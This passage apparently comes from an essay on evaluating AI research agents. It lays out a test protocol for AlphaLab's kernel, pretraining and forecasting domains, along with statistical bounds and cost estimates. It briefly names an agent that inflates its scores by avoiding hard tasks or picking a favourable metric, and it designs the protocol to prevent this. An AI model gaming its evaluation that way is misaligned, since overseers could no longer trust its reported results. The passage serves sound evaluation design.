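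The figures depend heavily on the human estimate. If people need only $1,000 for a 1% gain, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. Opus stayed close to or ahead of GPT-5.5 in every case, so the measure is better for comparing agents than for giving an exact figure for one. It also uses dollars in every domain, which avoids some of the problems of combining speedups with forecasting errors. But few domains have records of human effort as good as the speedrun's.

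### The protocol applied to AlphaLab

For AlphaLab's three headline domains, a test along these lines could look like this:

| | Kernels | Pretraining | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 50 tasks drawn at random from the 200, convolutions included | Time limit, model size and validation text | Several road networks, including some outside California |
| Hidden from the agent | Extra input shapes | A second validation text | The last few weeks of readings |
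| Specialist | A kernel-only agent with the same base model | The best public speedrun script, adapted to the task's limits | AutoGluon |
| Simple method | Greedy loop | Greedy loop | Greedy loop |
| Main score | Geometric mean speedup over the faster PyTorch version, with failures counted as 1 | Average bits per byte when the winning script is retrained | RMSE relative to last week's readings |

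Sampling the kernel tasks in advance would prevent the agent from improving its average by avoiding convolutions. Using several road networks would show whether the agent can handle traffic in general or only the sensors that dozens of earlier papers have studied.

This would be a fair test of whether AlphaLab beats simpler methods in these three domains, but it couldn't show that the agent works elsewhere, because its developers had written adapters for all three. Testing whether it does requires new domains for which AlphaLab has to write its own adapter, such as database queries, data compression, recommendation systems and models of protein structure. The evaluators should come from outside the agent, as in AlphaLab 2.0, so that the result doesn't depend on whether the agent chooses a good score. An agent's ability to choose a sensible score is worth testing separately.

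A reasonable test would use 12 new domains with two runs each. With the τ and σ of the earlier example, the standard error would be 3.1 points, about half that of three domains with five runs each. If AlphaLab beat the greedy loop in all 12 domains, the lower bound on its success rate would be 78%. If it won in nine, the bound would be 47%, which is too low to show that it wins more often than not.

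The computing costs are manageable. An AlphaLab campaign costs $150 to $200 in model fees, and Hogan and colleagues estimate that renting the processors would add about $100 to $600. At $250 to $800 each, 24 campaigns would cost $6,000 to $19,200. Giving a specialist and a greedy loop the same budget would triple this to between $18,000 and $58,000. Even the higher figure is about a seventh of what the 107 ScientistTwo problems cost. Building and checking 12 evaluators would probably cost more than the computing, but other developers could reuse them to test their own agents, as long as the final test data stayed secret.
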